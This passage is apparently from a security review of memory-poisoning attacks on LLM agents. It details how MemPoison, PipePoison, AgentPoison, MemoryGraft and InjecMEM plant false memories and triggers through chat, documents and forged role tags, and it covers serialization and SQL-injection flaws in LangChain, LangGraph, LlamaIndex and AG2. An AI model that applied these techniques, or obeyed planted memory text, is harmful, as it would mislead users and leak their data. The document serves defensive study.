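Extraction can also hide evidence of the attack. Suppose a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip security checks. A model that extracts facts may save only "User prefers to skip security checks." This omits the instruction to remember, which was the clearest sign of manipulation, so anyone who inspects the stored entry will see what looks like an ordinary preference.

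Attackers can exploit this by writing text that suits the extractor. One attack, also called *MemPoison*, does this while keeping a trigger. Wang and colleagues connect the trigger to the false statement in one sentence, which makes a model more likely to store both as a single fact. They make the trigger look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to copy names exactly. They also choose it so that texts containing it have embeddings similar to one another and different from those of ordinary memories.

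On LangMem, this attack succeeded on 77% to 83% of questions containing the trigger. The attack needed the connecting sentence. When Wang and colleagues removed it in tests on Mem0, the system stored the trigger and false statement in about half of the attempts but never retrieved the poisoned entry. The full attack still succeeded 77% to 89% of the time when they added another round of paraphrasing before storage and retrieval.

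These rates apply only when a later question contains the trigger. The attacker must arrange that, perhaps by hiding the trigger in a page the user asks about. Wang and colleagues argue that a web page could also deliver the attack text, but their main success rates measure only attacks delivered through conversation with the agent.

Pulipaka and colleagues tested delivery through documents. They used one model to write planted text and another to analyse why attempts had failed, repeating the process to create a template that would work with many documents and false memories. With the separate manager, which had stopped nearly all the fake reviews, the template succeeded in 54.2% of behaviour cases on Gemini and 86.4% on DeepSeek, but only 13.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

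False memories meant to influence an agent's actions were generally harder to insert than those about preferences or behaviour. But once the system had retrieved one for a related task, the agent followed it in 60% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted saving false memories but still followed them in 60% of these cases.

### Attacks designed for the whole process

Adding words that match future questions may help an attacker's false claim get retrieved, but it can also make the claim less prominent when the model extracts what to save. Zang and colleagues found that changes meant to improve retrieval reduced insertion success from 59.4% to 47.3% across the four earlier attacks.

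Their own method, PipePoison, works on all the stages together. The attacker runs a local copy of an agent and its memory system and scores each version of the planted text. Let $w$ measure how well the claim survives writing, $r$ whether a search finds it, and $u$ how strongly it influences the answer, all between 0 and 1. The method calculates a loss for each stage:

$$\ell_w = 1-w \qquad \ell_r = w(1-r) \qquad \ell_u = wr(1-u)$$

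The losses add up to $1-wru$, the total shortfall from a fully successful attack. In each round, the program revises the text to improve the stage with the largest loss. Suppose $w=0.9$, $r=0.2$ and $u=0.5$. The losses are 0.1, 0.72 and 0.09, so the program works on retrieval. If $w$ were only 0.3, the writing loss would be 0.7 and the retrieval loss 0.24. Retrieval would still have the lowest score, but the program would work on writing first because a search can't return a claim that the memory system never stored.

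Zang and colleagues tested this method on LangMem and LlamaIndex Memory, among other systems. With LangMem and LangGraph, the false claim made it into memory in 82% of cases and influenced the agent's later behaviour as intended in 80%. With LlamaIndex Memory and LangGraph, the rates were 75% and 74%. Zang and colleagues don't specify which LlamaIndex memory block they used. One block extracts facts while another keeps batches of messages, so the result can't be taken as a direct test of `FactExtractionMemoryBlock`.

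The small gap between the two rates suggests that extraction was the main barrier, since the agent usually used a false claim once LangMem had stored it. Extraction stopped 18% of PipePoison's attempts on LangMem with LangGraph, and between 31% and 67% of attempts by six older methods in the same setup.

The attacker in these tests knew which framework, memory system and models the victim used, but not what the victim's memory contained. In another test, Zang and colleagues prepared the text on some systems and used it on others. It still succeeded in 63% to 64% of cases when neither the memory system nor the agent framework had been used in the preparation.

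Some features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The agent's prompt told it to identify information that might be useful in future sessions, a broad rule of the kind Dash and colleagues criticise. The paper's example objective is a false budget for a family celebration, which contains little that a model would flag as suspicious. An instruction to send company files to an unknown server might be harder to insert.

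### The choice of extracting model

The model that decides what to save can matter more than the one that later reads the memory. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions while a separate system wrote the memories, and the attack succeeded 88% of the time. In HERMES, where the same model also decided what to store, it saved the planted medical advice in 20% of attempts and the attack succeeded in 12%. The attack succeeded more often in HERMES with other models, at 71% for GPT-5.4 and 100% for three others.

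The agents and tasks differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a cautious model can help more when it chooses what to store in memory than when it judges an entry that already looks like an established fact.

How often a model saves planted memories also depends on the program around it. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 saved nearly all their planted memories in a setup modelled on OpenAI's, but fewer when they presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. A model's score in one agent may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in a LangChain or LlamaIndex application.

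LlamaIndex lets developers choose a separate model to turn old messages into short facts for the fact block. That model can also store a stranger's claim as a fact about the user, so developers should test it against planted text before choosing a cheap one.

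## Vector-store memories and how their results enter the prompt

LlamaIndex's fact block puts its whole list into every prompt, including any planted fact. A vector store returns only the few entries most similar to the current request, so planted text must outrank enough of the user's genuine entries in the search ($R$ in the notation above) to enter the prompt. An attacker can prepare for this search by guessing what the user will ask.

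### How similarity search picks entries

One way to picture an embedding is as an arrow. Texts with similar meanings have arrows that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,e)=\frac{q\cdot e}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert}$$

Here $q$ is the embedding of the request and $e$ is the embedding of a stored entry. The top of the fraction multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the products. The bottom divides by the lengths of the embeddings, viewed as arrows, so that only their directions affect the score. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The program ranks the entries by score and returns the $k$ highest, a method called top-k selection.

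Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. A user asks where to send a client's invoice. The request has the embedding $(1, 0)$, and $k = 2$.

| Stored entry | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The client's billing address | $(0.8, 0.6)$ | 0.80 |
| A rule to confirm any change of address by phone | $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.60 |
| Planted: the expected question, with a false address as the answer | $(1, 0)$ | 1.00 |

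Every vector here has length 1, so the score for the billing address is the dot product, $1 \times 0.8 + 0 \times 0.6 = 0.80$.

Before the entry is planted, the search returns the billing address and the phone rule. The planted entry displaces the phone rule, so the model receives both the false address and the true one, with no instruction to check which is right. A second planted entry would displace the true address too.

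A planted entry that contains an answer as well as the question would score slightly below perfect, but it only has to score above 0.60 to enter the prompt. It has an advantage over genuine entries, which people write to record something, because an attacker can word it to match a question.

The formula uses only the two embeddings, so the score doesn't depend on who wrote an entry, when they wrote it or whether it is true. A high score is evidence only of relevance. A minimum score wouldn't help in this example, because a cut-off of 0.70 would remove the phone rule and keep the planted entry.

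Top-k selection without a cut-off also returns $k$ entries when nothing in the store is relevant. A poisoned entry in a nearly empty memory therefore comes back for almost any request. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) found this problem with EHRAgent, a health-records agent that starts with only four stored examples. Almost every attack they tried worked well against such a small memory, so they added 700 examples to make the test harder. New users, whose agents have stored little, are probably easier targets for the same reason.

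### Inside LlamaIndex's vector block

`VectorMemoryBlock` receives the same flushed messages as the fact block but keeps their text instead of extracting facts. LlamaIndex's published code stores each flushed batch as one entry with one embedding. In the earlier example, the first five turns, including the email with the false billing address, left the queue at turn 31. The block would store all five turns, about 3,500 tokens, as a single entry.

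Batching can help or hinder an attack. The embedding represents everything in the batch, so the email may match a question about invoices less closely than it would alone. But a question about any subject in the batch can retrieve the whole batch. If the user discussed a hotel in turn three, a later question about hotels may also return the invoice email.

The block searches with the text of the last five messages, whatever their roles. If each turn has four messages, a search at the start of a turn uses the new request and the whole previous turn, including the tool result. A web page that the agent read one turn ago can therefore affect which memories the block retrieves. If an attack needs a trigger in a later request, an outsider's page could supply it without the user typing it. A long page could also make up most of the search text and leave the user's question with little influence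 on the results.

The search covers batches from the current session and returns the two most similar. It has no minimum score, although LlamaIndex's guide mentions that developers can add a processing step to apply one. With the figures used earlier, the second batch reaches the block at turn 36 and the third at turn 41. Before turn 41 the search has at most two batches to choose from, so the block returns the email with every request from turn 31 to turn 40, whatever the subject. Two batches take up about 7,000 tokens and fit into the 9,000 that `Memory` leaves for its blocks when the history is full. Adding this block therefore undoes the benefit of the flush, at least for a while.

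The block labels each stored message by writing a tag with the message's role before the text and a closing tag after it, so the email comes back marked as a tool result. This is more than the fact block preserves. However, the block doesn't escape characters in the text that could pass for a tag. If an email contained tags in the same format, it could appear to end early, and the text after that could appear to be a separate message from the user. The code shows that an attacker can forge the label, but only a test could show how often a model would treat the forged label as real.

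### One block for several sessions

The session filter normally limits LlamaIndex's vector block to a single conversation, even though LlamaIndex calls its blocks long-term memory. A poisoned batch should therefore stay in the thread where it began.

The June 2026 version of the code appears to break this rule if one block object serves more than one session. On the first search, the block creates a filter for the current session ID and saves it in its own query settings. On later searches, it keeps any session filter already in those settings without comparing the filter's ID with the current one.

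Suppose Alice and Bob use a service that has created one block for everybody, and Alice's request comes first. The block saves a filter for her session and reuses it when Bob sends a request. It therefore searches Alice's batches and puts parts of her conversation into Bob's prompt, along with any poisoned text from her session. It doesn't retrieve Bob's own older messages. The block seems to file new batches under the right session, so Bob's messages shouldn't reach Alice. Every later user is affected in the same way as Bob for as long as the program keeps that block object.

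This finding comes from reading the code, not from a demonstrated attack, and LlamaIndex may have changed the code since. The fault doesn't affect applications that create a new block for each session, even if the blocks share a vector store, because each block has its own filter. But a developer might well create a single block when the program starts, since the block holds the database connection and the embedding model. To test a given version, one can store an entry under each of two session IDs through one block, search under the first ID, and then search under the second. The fault is present if the second search returns the first session's entry.

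The documentation for LlamaIndex's TypeScript version of the block describes the session filter as "automatically included" and gives the same default of two results. This is clearly the intended behaviour in both languages, but it doesn't establish what happens when a program reuses a block.

### The LangChain and AutoGen versions

LangChain's older `VectorStoreRetrieverMemory` stores smaller entries, each containing one user input and the program's answer, and searches them using only the new input. An email that the agent reads while producing an answer enters this memory only if the answer repeats it, and a web page from the previous turn doesn't directly affect the search. LangGraph's newer store can also search by similarity.

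AutoGen's `ChromaDBVectorMemory` stores whatever the application adds to it. The examples in Microsoft's guide, *Memory and RAG*, return the two or three best entries and set a minimum score of 0.4. In one example, the user asks "What is AgentChat?" and the search returns three passages from AutoGen's own documentation, with scores between 0.46 and 0.49. A planted passage worded to match that question would probably score higher. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would remove all the genuine passages and might leave only the planted one.

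In the same example, an outsider's text can get into the store without any conversation. A small program downloads web pages, removes the HTML tags, splits the text into 1,500-character pieces and adds each piece to memory. Four pages of documentation became 72 entries. Anyone who can edit a page before the program downloads it can write to the agent's memory. Removing the tags also removes any styling that hid a sentence from human readers, but the sentence itself stays in the text.

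The program saves each page's web address with its entries, which gives developers a basic record of where the content came from. The examples don't use the address to filter searches, and Microsoft lists metadata filtering as something to add for production. Developers also have to keep users' memories separate. The first example puts preferences into a collection named `preferences`, with no user ID, so a service that copied this for all its customers would search everyone's preferences on every request.

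### Where the text goes in the prompt

Once the search has chosen an entry, the framework inserts it into the prompt. Developers expect a model to give system messages more authority than user messages, and user messages more than tool results, so an email retrieved from memory should have no more authority than it had when it arrived. None of the standard placements in AutoGen or LlamaIndex guarantees this.

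As described earlier, AutoGen's `ListMemory` skips the search and adds every entry as a system message. In an example from Microsoft's guide, the memory contains a preference for metric units, and the user asks only for the weather in New York. The weather tool defaults to imperial units, but because of the stored preference, the agent calls it with metric units and gets the temperature in Celsius. This helps the user, but a false billing address in memory could change an invoice in the same way.

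The guide doesn't specify which role `ChromaDBVectorMemory` results take. It shows how to print the messages in an agent's context, and developers should use this to check where retrieved text appears.

LlamaIndex places retrieved memory in the system message by default, and the `insert_method` setting can switch this to the latest user message. In either case the memory comes first, before the developer's instructions or the user's request. If the history has no system message, `Memory` creates one that contains only retrieved memory. With the default setting, the email that left the queue as a tool message at turn 31 therefore returns in the same turn as part of the system message, with only its tag to show where it came from.

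Neither setting is clearly safer. Putting retrieved text in the system message gives an outsider's claim the highest rank, but putting it in the user message makes the claim look like part of the user's current request. Developers who write their own block can instead have it return complete messages, each with its own role. `Memory` places these at the start of the history without merging them into the system or user message.

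The main attack studies on retrieved memory didn't vary the message role while keeping the entry, the model and the request the same. Dash and colleagues' comparison of HERMES and OpenClaw can't isolate the effect of the role either. The advice to keep retrieved text out of the system message therefore rests on how developers expect roles to work rather than on a measured difference.

### Three attacks on retrieved memory

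Researchers have tested attackers with very different access to the store. Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker who can write to the database. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) used a document that the agent reads, and *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a single exchange with the agent. The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

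| Attack | What the attacker needs | Entries planted | Retrieval | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | Write access to part of the database, a copy of the embedding model, and a trigger in the victim's request | 20, 4 and 2, in three agents | All returned entries poisoned in 81.2% of tests | Harmful final result in 62.6% of tests |
| MemoryGraft | A document whose code the agent runs | 10 of 110 | 47.9% of returned entries poisoned | No rate reported |
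| InjecMEM on MemoryOS | One exchange and a copy of the agent's language model | 1 | Poisoned entry returned for 46.5% of requests | Target output in 76.6% of cases after retrieval, 35.6% overall |
| InjecMEM on MemGPT | The same | 1 | 37.2% of requests | 48.6% after retrieval, 18.1% overall |

### AgentPoison: a reserved region for the trigger

In the worked example, the attacker had to guess the user's question. AgentPoison avoids this with its trigger, which appears in both the planted entries and the victim's request. The attacker chooses the trigger so that any request containing it lands in a part of the embedding space with no ordinary entries. The planted entries land there too, so they are the request's nearest neighbours.

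Two quantities guide the choice. Let $E$ be the embedding model, $x$ the trigger, $Q$ the set of sample requests, and $q_j \oplus x$ a sample request with the trigger added. Let $c_1,\dots,c_N$ be the centres of the $N$ main clusters of ordinary entries, and $\bar E$ the average embedding of the requests with the trigger.

$$L_{\text{uni}}=-\frac{1}{N|Q|}\sum_{n}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-c_n\rVert$$

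$$L_{\text{cpt}}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{j}\lVert E(q_j\oplus x)-\bar E\rVert$$

Lowering $L_{\text{uni}}$ moves the requests away from the ordinary entries, and lowering $L_{\text{cpt}}$ moves them closer together. The attack program replaces one token of the trigger at a time to lower a weighted sum of the two. It also checks that the trigger reads fairly naturally and that the planted entries still lead the model to the harmful action.

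Chen and colleagues tested a driving agent with 23,000 stored experiences, a question-answering agent with 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and EHRAgent with its enlarged memory. The planted entries made up less than 0.1% of the first two memories and about 0.3% of the third. Accuracy on requests without the trigger fell by an average of only 0.74%, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack. Even with a single planted entry, the average retrieval rate was 62%.

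The paper's abstract reports an attack success rate above 80%, but that matches the figure for retrieval. The rate for a harmful final result, such as a collision, was 62.6%, and this may include ordinary mistakes. In one LLaMA 3 version of EHRAgent, the model chose the target action in only 7.7% of cases after retrieval, yet the paper reports the harmful result in 68.9% of tests. The same agent was right only 32.8% of the time without an attack.

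As a simple defence, a model rephrased each request before the search, but the harmful result still occurred in 50% of tests on the driving agent and 62% on the question-answering agent. LangMem's extraction, described above, was much more effective against the same attack.

AgentPoison is now mainly of historical interest, because it used GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 and because few outsiders can both write to a company's database and put a trigger into a user's request. Chen and colleagues point out that a memory built from public sources such as Wikipedia would give an attacker the write access. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes a later attack that plants its records through ordinary queries, without database access.

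### MemoryGraft: false records of success

Some agents store records of completed tasks and use them as examples for similar tasks. Srivastava and He attacked one such agent, MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, which analyses data by writing and running code. They ran it with GPT-4o. The attacker supplies a file that looks like project documentation and contains a block of code. When the agent reads the file, it runs the code, which builds a memory store and saves it where later sessions will load it.

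The new store contains 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones. Each poisoned record contains a question a user might ask, bad advice in reply, and tags such as "validated" and "safe". In one record, the question is how to check a data file quickly, and the advice is for the agent to skip the checks and mark them as passed.

DataInterpreter combines the results of two searches, one that ranks records by shared words and one that ranks them by embeddings. Each search returns its top three records, so a poisoned record can enter the prompt through either one. Across 12 test questions, 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved were poisoned (48%), although poisoned records made up 9% of the store.

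This is good evidence that a few well-worded entries can crowd out many others, but the test was small. Srivastava and He wrote the questions by hand, and the attacker's code supplied the harmless records as well as the poisoned ones. Poisoned records might be retrieved less often from a store with thousands of a company's own records. The pooled figure also doesn't show how many of the 12 questions returned at least one poisoned record.

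The study's larger gap is that it doesn't measure how often the agent adopts the unsafe shortcuts after retrieving them. Srivastava and He state that it does adopt them, but they give no rate and acknowledge that they focused on retrieval. The attack also depends on an agent that runs code from documents it reads. An attacker who can get code run this way could do damage immediately, without any memory. With memory, the bad advice also remains available to later sessions after the document is gone.

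### InjecMEM: one entry for a whole topic

InjecMEM assumes an attacker who has no access to the database, doesn't know how the memory system works, and gets one exchange with the agent. The attacker wants to affect the answer to every later question on a topic such as health, so the injected entry has to match many different questions. The entry in the worked example matched a single question perfectly but might match others poorly.

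Tian and colleagues mainly tested MemoryOS, a research system that stores conversations by topic. It compares a new exchange $p$ with the summary $\sigma(g)$ of each topic group $g$ by mixing two scores:

$$\mathrm{sim}(p,g)=\lambda\cos\big(E(p),E(\sigma(g))\big)+(1-\lambda)f(p,\sigma(g))$$

Here $f$ measures the overlap in keywords picked out by a language model, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between cosine similarity and keyword overlap. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an exchange with a cosine of 0.6 and a keyword score of 0.2 scores 0.4 overall. If the attacker raises the keyword score to 0.8 by naming the topic and its common terms, the total rises to 0.7.

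The planted text therefore begins with what Tian and colleagues call an anchor. An anchor for health names the topic, gives a few keywords and lists dozens of common symptoms. It matches many questions fairly well, though none perfectly.

On the first relevant question after the attack, an ordinary paragraph about the topic was retrieved almost as often as the anchor (58.1% versus 61.4%). Over the first 50 questions, the paragraph's retrieval rate fell to 8.8% and the anchor's to 35.4%. Both fell because new exchanges on the same topic entered the memory and competed with the planted one, so a user's continued activity gradually gives some protection.

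The second part of the planted text is a string that forces a fixed output once the entry is in the prompt. Retrieved memories vary in length and order, so the attacker can't know where the string will appear. Tian and colleagues wrote 13 sample prompts of between 372 and 1,958 words, placed the string at different depths, and adjusted its tokens to make the target output more likely on average:

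$$L(c)=\mathbb{E}_{(i,p)}\left[-\log P\left(y^\ast\mid C_{i,p}(c)\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $y^\ast$ is the target output and $C_{i,p}(c)$ is sample prompt $i$ with the string $c$ at position $p$. A lower $L$ means the string works in more of the prompts and positions.

Three older methods, including a plain written instruction, never produced the target output, although the search often returned their entries. This offers limited reassurance because the target was a fixed insult and a refusal to answer, which a model has no reason to produce. Planting a false billing address is much easier because the model only has to accept it as true. In experiments by Dash, Pulipaka and their colleagues, agents often acted on plausible false statements.

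The results on MemGPT, an older agent with its own memory, are the closest these studies come to testing placement. Tian and colleagues took the string they had prepared for MemoryOS and reused it on MemGPT, where its success rate after retrieval fell from 76.6% to 48.6%. They attribute the drop to how MemGPT formats retrieved text. Prompt layout can evidently make a large difference, though this comparison can't separate the effect of roles from that of wording and position.

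The attacker also needs to know which language model the agent uses. A string prepared on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on a fine-tuned copy of that model but failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. When the string was prepared on two Qwen sizes at once, it worked on the 14-billion version 64.2% of the time after being retrieved. A string prepared for Qwen and Mistral together still failed on Llama, so the attacker had to join three separate strings to cover all three families. Tian and colleagues didn't test closed commercial models, whose internals an attacker can't use to prepare a string.

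The main tests also assume that the attacker's exchange is stored in the same memory the victim later searches. If a service kept a separate memory for each user, the attacker would need another route, such as an email that a compromised tool passes to the agent. Tian and colleagues describe that route, but their main success rates come from direct exchanges.

Filters on the search results helped only a little. Three detectors of malicious prompts reduced retrieval from 46.5% to between 35.2% and 39.1%, and blocked less than 1% of harmless exchanges. A filter for unusual text could stop the attack entirely, but only at settings that blocked at least 71.8% of harmless exchanges, which would make the memory nearly useless.

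InjecMEM needs the memory system to return its string word for word. LlamaIndex's vector block stores the original text, so it resembles the systems in these tests more than the fact block does. But it would also store the planted exchange in one batch with several ordinary turns, which might weaken the anchor's match with later questions. A developer using the block could measure this by planting a harmless marker in one turn and counting how often later questions retrieve it.

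## Loading saved state: serialization and database flaws

The attacks described so far depend on how a model responds to stored text. Stored content can also do harm earlier, while the program is loading it from a file or database. If the loading code treats an attacker's data as part of the program, the attacker may be able to steal an API key or run commands on the server, even if the model doesn't follow malicious instructions.

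Researchers have reported such flaws in LangChain, LangGraph, LlamaIndex and a fork of AutoGen. Most have a CVE number (the standard identifier for a software vulnerability) and a severity score from 0 to 10. Anyone who can get the agent to read their text may be able to exploit some of these flaws, while others require control over a database search or permission to write to the database.

### How a model's reply turns into an object

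A running program holds each message as an object, which combines data with a class that determines what the program can do with the object. Serialization converts the object into text or bytes for storage, and deserialization rebuilds the object from the stored copy.

LangChain's core library saves and loads objects with the functions `dumps()` and `loads()`. When `dumps()` saves one of LangChain's own objects, it writes a dictionary (a set of labelled values) that includes the label `lc`. When `loads()` finds that label, it builds an object of the class named in the dictionary.

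A dictionary from outside might contain the same label, so `dumps()` has to escape the dictionary by adding a wrapper that marks it as plain data. It didn't do this until December 2025. *PYSEC-2026-373* (2026), an entry in OSV's database of open-source vulnerabilities, covers this flaw, CVE-2025-68664, and rates it 9.3, or critical.

An outside attacker could exploit the flaw through the model's output. A model's message in LangChain has free-form fields such as `additional_kwargs` and `response_metadata`, and the model's output can influence their contents. Suppose an agent reads a web page containing the attacker's hidden instructions, and the resulting output puts a dictionary with the `lc` label into one of these fields. `dumps()` saves the dictionary unescaped with the rest of the message. When the program later calls `loads()`, it builds the object the attacker described. The attacker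 doesn't need access to the database, because the application saves and reloads the data itself.

The forged role tags in LlamaIndex's vector block rely on a similar failure to escape content, but a model may ignore them, whereas `loads()` always applies its rule.

### What the flaw exposed

Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata discovered the flaw, and Cyata (2025) described two ways to steal secrets with it. In the first, the planted dictionary named an environment variable, a setting stored outside the code that often holds an API key. By default, `loads()` filled in the variable's value. If the result became part of the conversation history, the key would appear in the model's prompt, and the model might repeat it to the attacker.

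The second method worked even if the attacker couldn't see any replies. `loads()` only built classes on an allowlist, but one permitted class, in LangChain's Amazon integration, sent a web request as soon as the program created it. The attacker could choose the address and have the request include a secret.

Porat found no way to run arbitrary code through `loads()` alone, but the allowlist included a prompt template that could run code if the application later filled it in.

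The advisory's list of 12 vulnerable patterns includes `RunnableWithMessageHistory`, an older LangChain component that loads the chat history before each call and saves it afterward. The most common attack route was through older streaming functions, which serialize and rebuild the model's output as it arrives. An application could therefore be vulnerable even if it had no long-term memory.

NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the fixed versions as 0.3.81 and 1.2.5. Its analysts gave the flaw a lower score, 8.2, because they assumed the damage would stay within the vulnerable component. LangChain added the missing escape, narrowed the default allowlist, stopped filling in environment variables by default and blocked the risky template format. The JavaScript version of LangChain had a closely related flaw, CVE-2025-68665.

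### Forged messages in the history

LangChain fixed related code again in 2026. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2564* (2026), some older functions still loaded data with the widest allowlist (CVE-2026-44843). An attacker could send a dictionary describing a LangChain message, and the program could turn it into a real message and save it in a chat history. The attacker could choose the message's role, so the text might return in later calls as a system message or a model reply. This would poison the memory without any model saving the text itself.

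The attack works only if the application accepts structured data from users, such as JSON, and passes it to an affected LangChain function without checking it. A chat service that accepts only plain text is unlikely to be vulnerable. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fix the flaw and block a way to bypass the escaping that LangChain added in December. LangChain has deprecated `RunnableWithMessageHistory` as part of the fix.

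### LangGraph's checkpoints

LangGraph's checkpointers use a different serializer, `JsonPlusSerializer`, which normally saves data in a binary format, msgpack. Before version 3.0.0 of the `langgraph-checkpoint` package, it switched to JSON if the data contained a certain kind of invalid character. When loading the JSON, it could call any Python function named in it, including one that runs system commands. OSV's *GHSA-wwqv-p2pp-99h5* (2025) covers this flaw, CVE-2025-64439.

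The advisory demonstrates the attack with two requests to the same thread. The first saves the harmful data in a checkpoint, and the second loads the checkpoint and runs the attacker's command. The attacker doesn't need database access, but the application has to save a dictionary the attacker wrote. An ordinary chat message shouldn't be enough, because the serializer saves it as text. An application that stores a tool's JSON output in an extra state field might be more exposed.

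Two flaws disclosed in 2026 require much more access. CVE-2026-28277 affects msgpack checkpoints and CVE-2026-48775 affects JSON ones. In both cases, someone who can edit stored checkpoints may be able to run code when the program loads them. GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026) and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2573* (2026) describe the flaws as ways to worsen an existing break-in. For example, the application may hold cloud credentials that let the intruder reach other systems.

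Upgrading doesn't fully close the msgpack flaw, because by default the newer version still rebuilds types that aren't on its allowlist and only logs a warning. To block them, the developer must turn on strict mode with `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK`. LangGraph then permits only a small set of built-in types, common LangChain messages and the types that the developer declared for the agent's state. Some custom checkpointers don't support this list, and LangGraph may then log a warning and skip the check.

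OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2574* (2026) describes a related flaw in LangGraph's cache, CVE-2026-27794. If msgpack failed, the cache could fall back on pickle, a Python format that can run code when loaded. TuxCare notes that caching is off by default and that an attacker needs write access to the cache, for example because its server has no password.

### Search filters that rewrite the query

An attacker may be able to feed a false checkpoint to the loader without breaking into the database. Suppose an application lets users search earlier checkpoints by topic. The server turns the search into an SQL database query for checkpoints where a certain field has a certain value.

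LangGraph's SQLite checkpointer sent a field's value to the database separately from the query but inserted the field's name into the query text. Anyone who could choose the name could change the query, an attack called SQL injection. OSV's *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c* (2025) covers this flaw, CVE-2025-67644.

In the simplest attack, the user adds a condition that is true of every row, and the search returns everyone's checkpoints. According to the advisory, people who can choose field names may already have permission to query the database, so they might gain little. But if the application relies on a `user_id` field to separate customers, one customer could read another's conversations.

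*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) combines the injection with the msgpack flaw. The altered query returns a fake checkpoint that was never in the database. The checkpointer loads it like a real one, which runs the attacker's code. The attacker therefore needs control of the search filter but no permission to write to the database.

Porat reported both flaws to LangChain in November 2025. LangChain fixed the injection in December, which stopped attackers from chaining the two flaws, and addressed the msgpack flaw in March 2026. The March advisory mentioned no known practical attack on existing deployments, but Porat's method would still threaten a server without the December fix.

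Only self-hosted applications that used the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the `get_state_history()` filter were exposed to this chain. LangChain's hosted service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable.

The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had a similar injection flaw, CVE-2026-27022. Porat says version 1.0.2 fixed it, but The Hacker News (2026) lists only versions before 1.0.1 as affected, so 1.0.2 is the safer minimum.

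LangGraph's SQLite store also had injection flaws that let attackers bypass access controls, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025). The checkpointer's December release further changed how the store handles filter values.

Several LlamaIndex vector-store integrations were vulnerable to SQL injection. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (*CVE-2025-1793*, 2025), attackers could write data as well as read it, and the risk to other users' data depended on how a web application used the library. The flaw could give an attacker the write access that AgentPoison assumes.

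### Pickle in LlamaIndex and AutoGen's fork

Pickle is dangerous because a pickle file can contain function calls, which Python runs while loading the file. A program should therefore never load a pickle file that an outsider could have written or changed.

LlamaIndex's `JsonPickleSerializer`, which can save workflow state, tried to load data as pickle first. GitLab's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) classifies this as incomplete documentation, which suggests that a newer version may warn developers without making untrusted files safe to load. OSV's *CVE-2025-3108* (2025) rates the flaw 7.5 (high) and lists versions 0.12.27 to 0.12.40 as affected. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2025-3108 llama-index-core* rates it medium and starts the range earlier, at 0.11.15.

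There seems to be no public advisory about how Microsoft's AutoGen loads saved state. The known problems are in AG2, a separately maintained fork of AutoGen. The two are easy to confuse because the `autogen` package on PyPI, Python's package index, installs AG2. Aikido (2026) reports that versions 0.9.2 to 0.11.5 of that package included a disk cache with a pickle flaw, which version 0.12.0 fixed by making the cache optional.

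In April 2026 a contributor reported more places where AG2 loaded pickle data, including two other caches and the folder where Teachability keeps its memories (amabito, 2026, *fix(deserialization): replace pickle.loads with JSON across all sinks*). Someone who could put a file in that folder could run code the next time the agent started. This was one contributor's proposed fix, so it carries less weight than a confirmed advisory.

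### What each flaw requires

The table groups the LangChain, LangGraph and LlamaIndex flaws by the access an attacker needs. The scores measure how serious a flaw is when its conditions are met, so they don't show how many applications are vulnerable.

| What the attacker needs | Flaw | Score | Fixed or first unaffected version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence over the model's output | LangChain core, CVE-2025-68664 | 9.3 | 0.3.81 or 1.2.5 |
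| Structured input that the application doesn't check | LangChain core, CVE-2026-44843 | 8.2 | 0.3.85 or 1.3.3 |
| A way to get chosen data saved in a checkpoint | LangGraph JSON fallback, CVE-2025-64439 | 7.4 | `langgraph-checkpoint` 3.0.0 |
| Control of a search filter's field names | SQLite checkpointer, CVE-2025-67644 | 7.3 | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.1 |
| Control of a search filter's field names | Redis checkpointer, CVE-2026-27022 | 6.5 | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` 1.0.2 |
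| Input that reaches a vulnerable SQL query | LlamaIndex vector stores, CVE-2025-1793 | 9.8 | 0.12.28 |
| Control of saved data that the program loads | LlamaIndex pickle serializer, CVE-2025-3108 | 7.5 | 0.12.41 |
| Write access to checkpoints, or the SQLite injection | LangGraph msgpack loading, CVE-2026-28277 | 6.8 | `langgraph` 1.0.10, with strict mode on |
| Write access to checkpoints | LangGraph JSON loading, CVE-2026-48775 | 6.8 | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.1.1 |
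| Write access to the cache | LangGraph cache, CVE-2026-27794 | 6.6 | `langgraph-checkpoint` 4.0.0 |

### What safer loading prevents

JSON on its own is a safe format because it represents only plain data, such as text, numbers and lists. But LangChain and LangGraph added rules that turned some JSON dictionaries into objects, and attackers could exploit those rules. A developer who needs to rebuild objects can limit the damage with an allowlist of classes. The list has to be short, and someone has to check what each class does when the program creates an object from it, because the class that could leak secrets from LangChain was already on the allowlist.

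Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending values to the database separately from the query's instructions. The SQLite checkpointer already did this for values, so field names need protection too. Where a database doesn't accept a name as a parameter, the program can check the name against a fixed list of allowed names.

Database permissions limit who can edit checkpoints and entries directly. A read-only account for the history search would also stop an injected query from changing stored data. But it wouldn't have stopped Porat's chain, because the altered query only had to return a false row.

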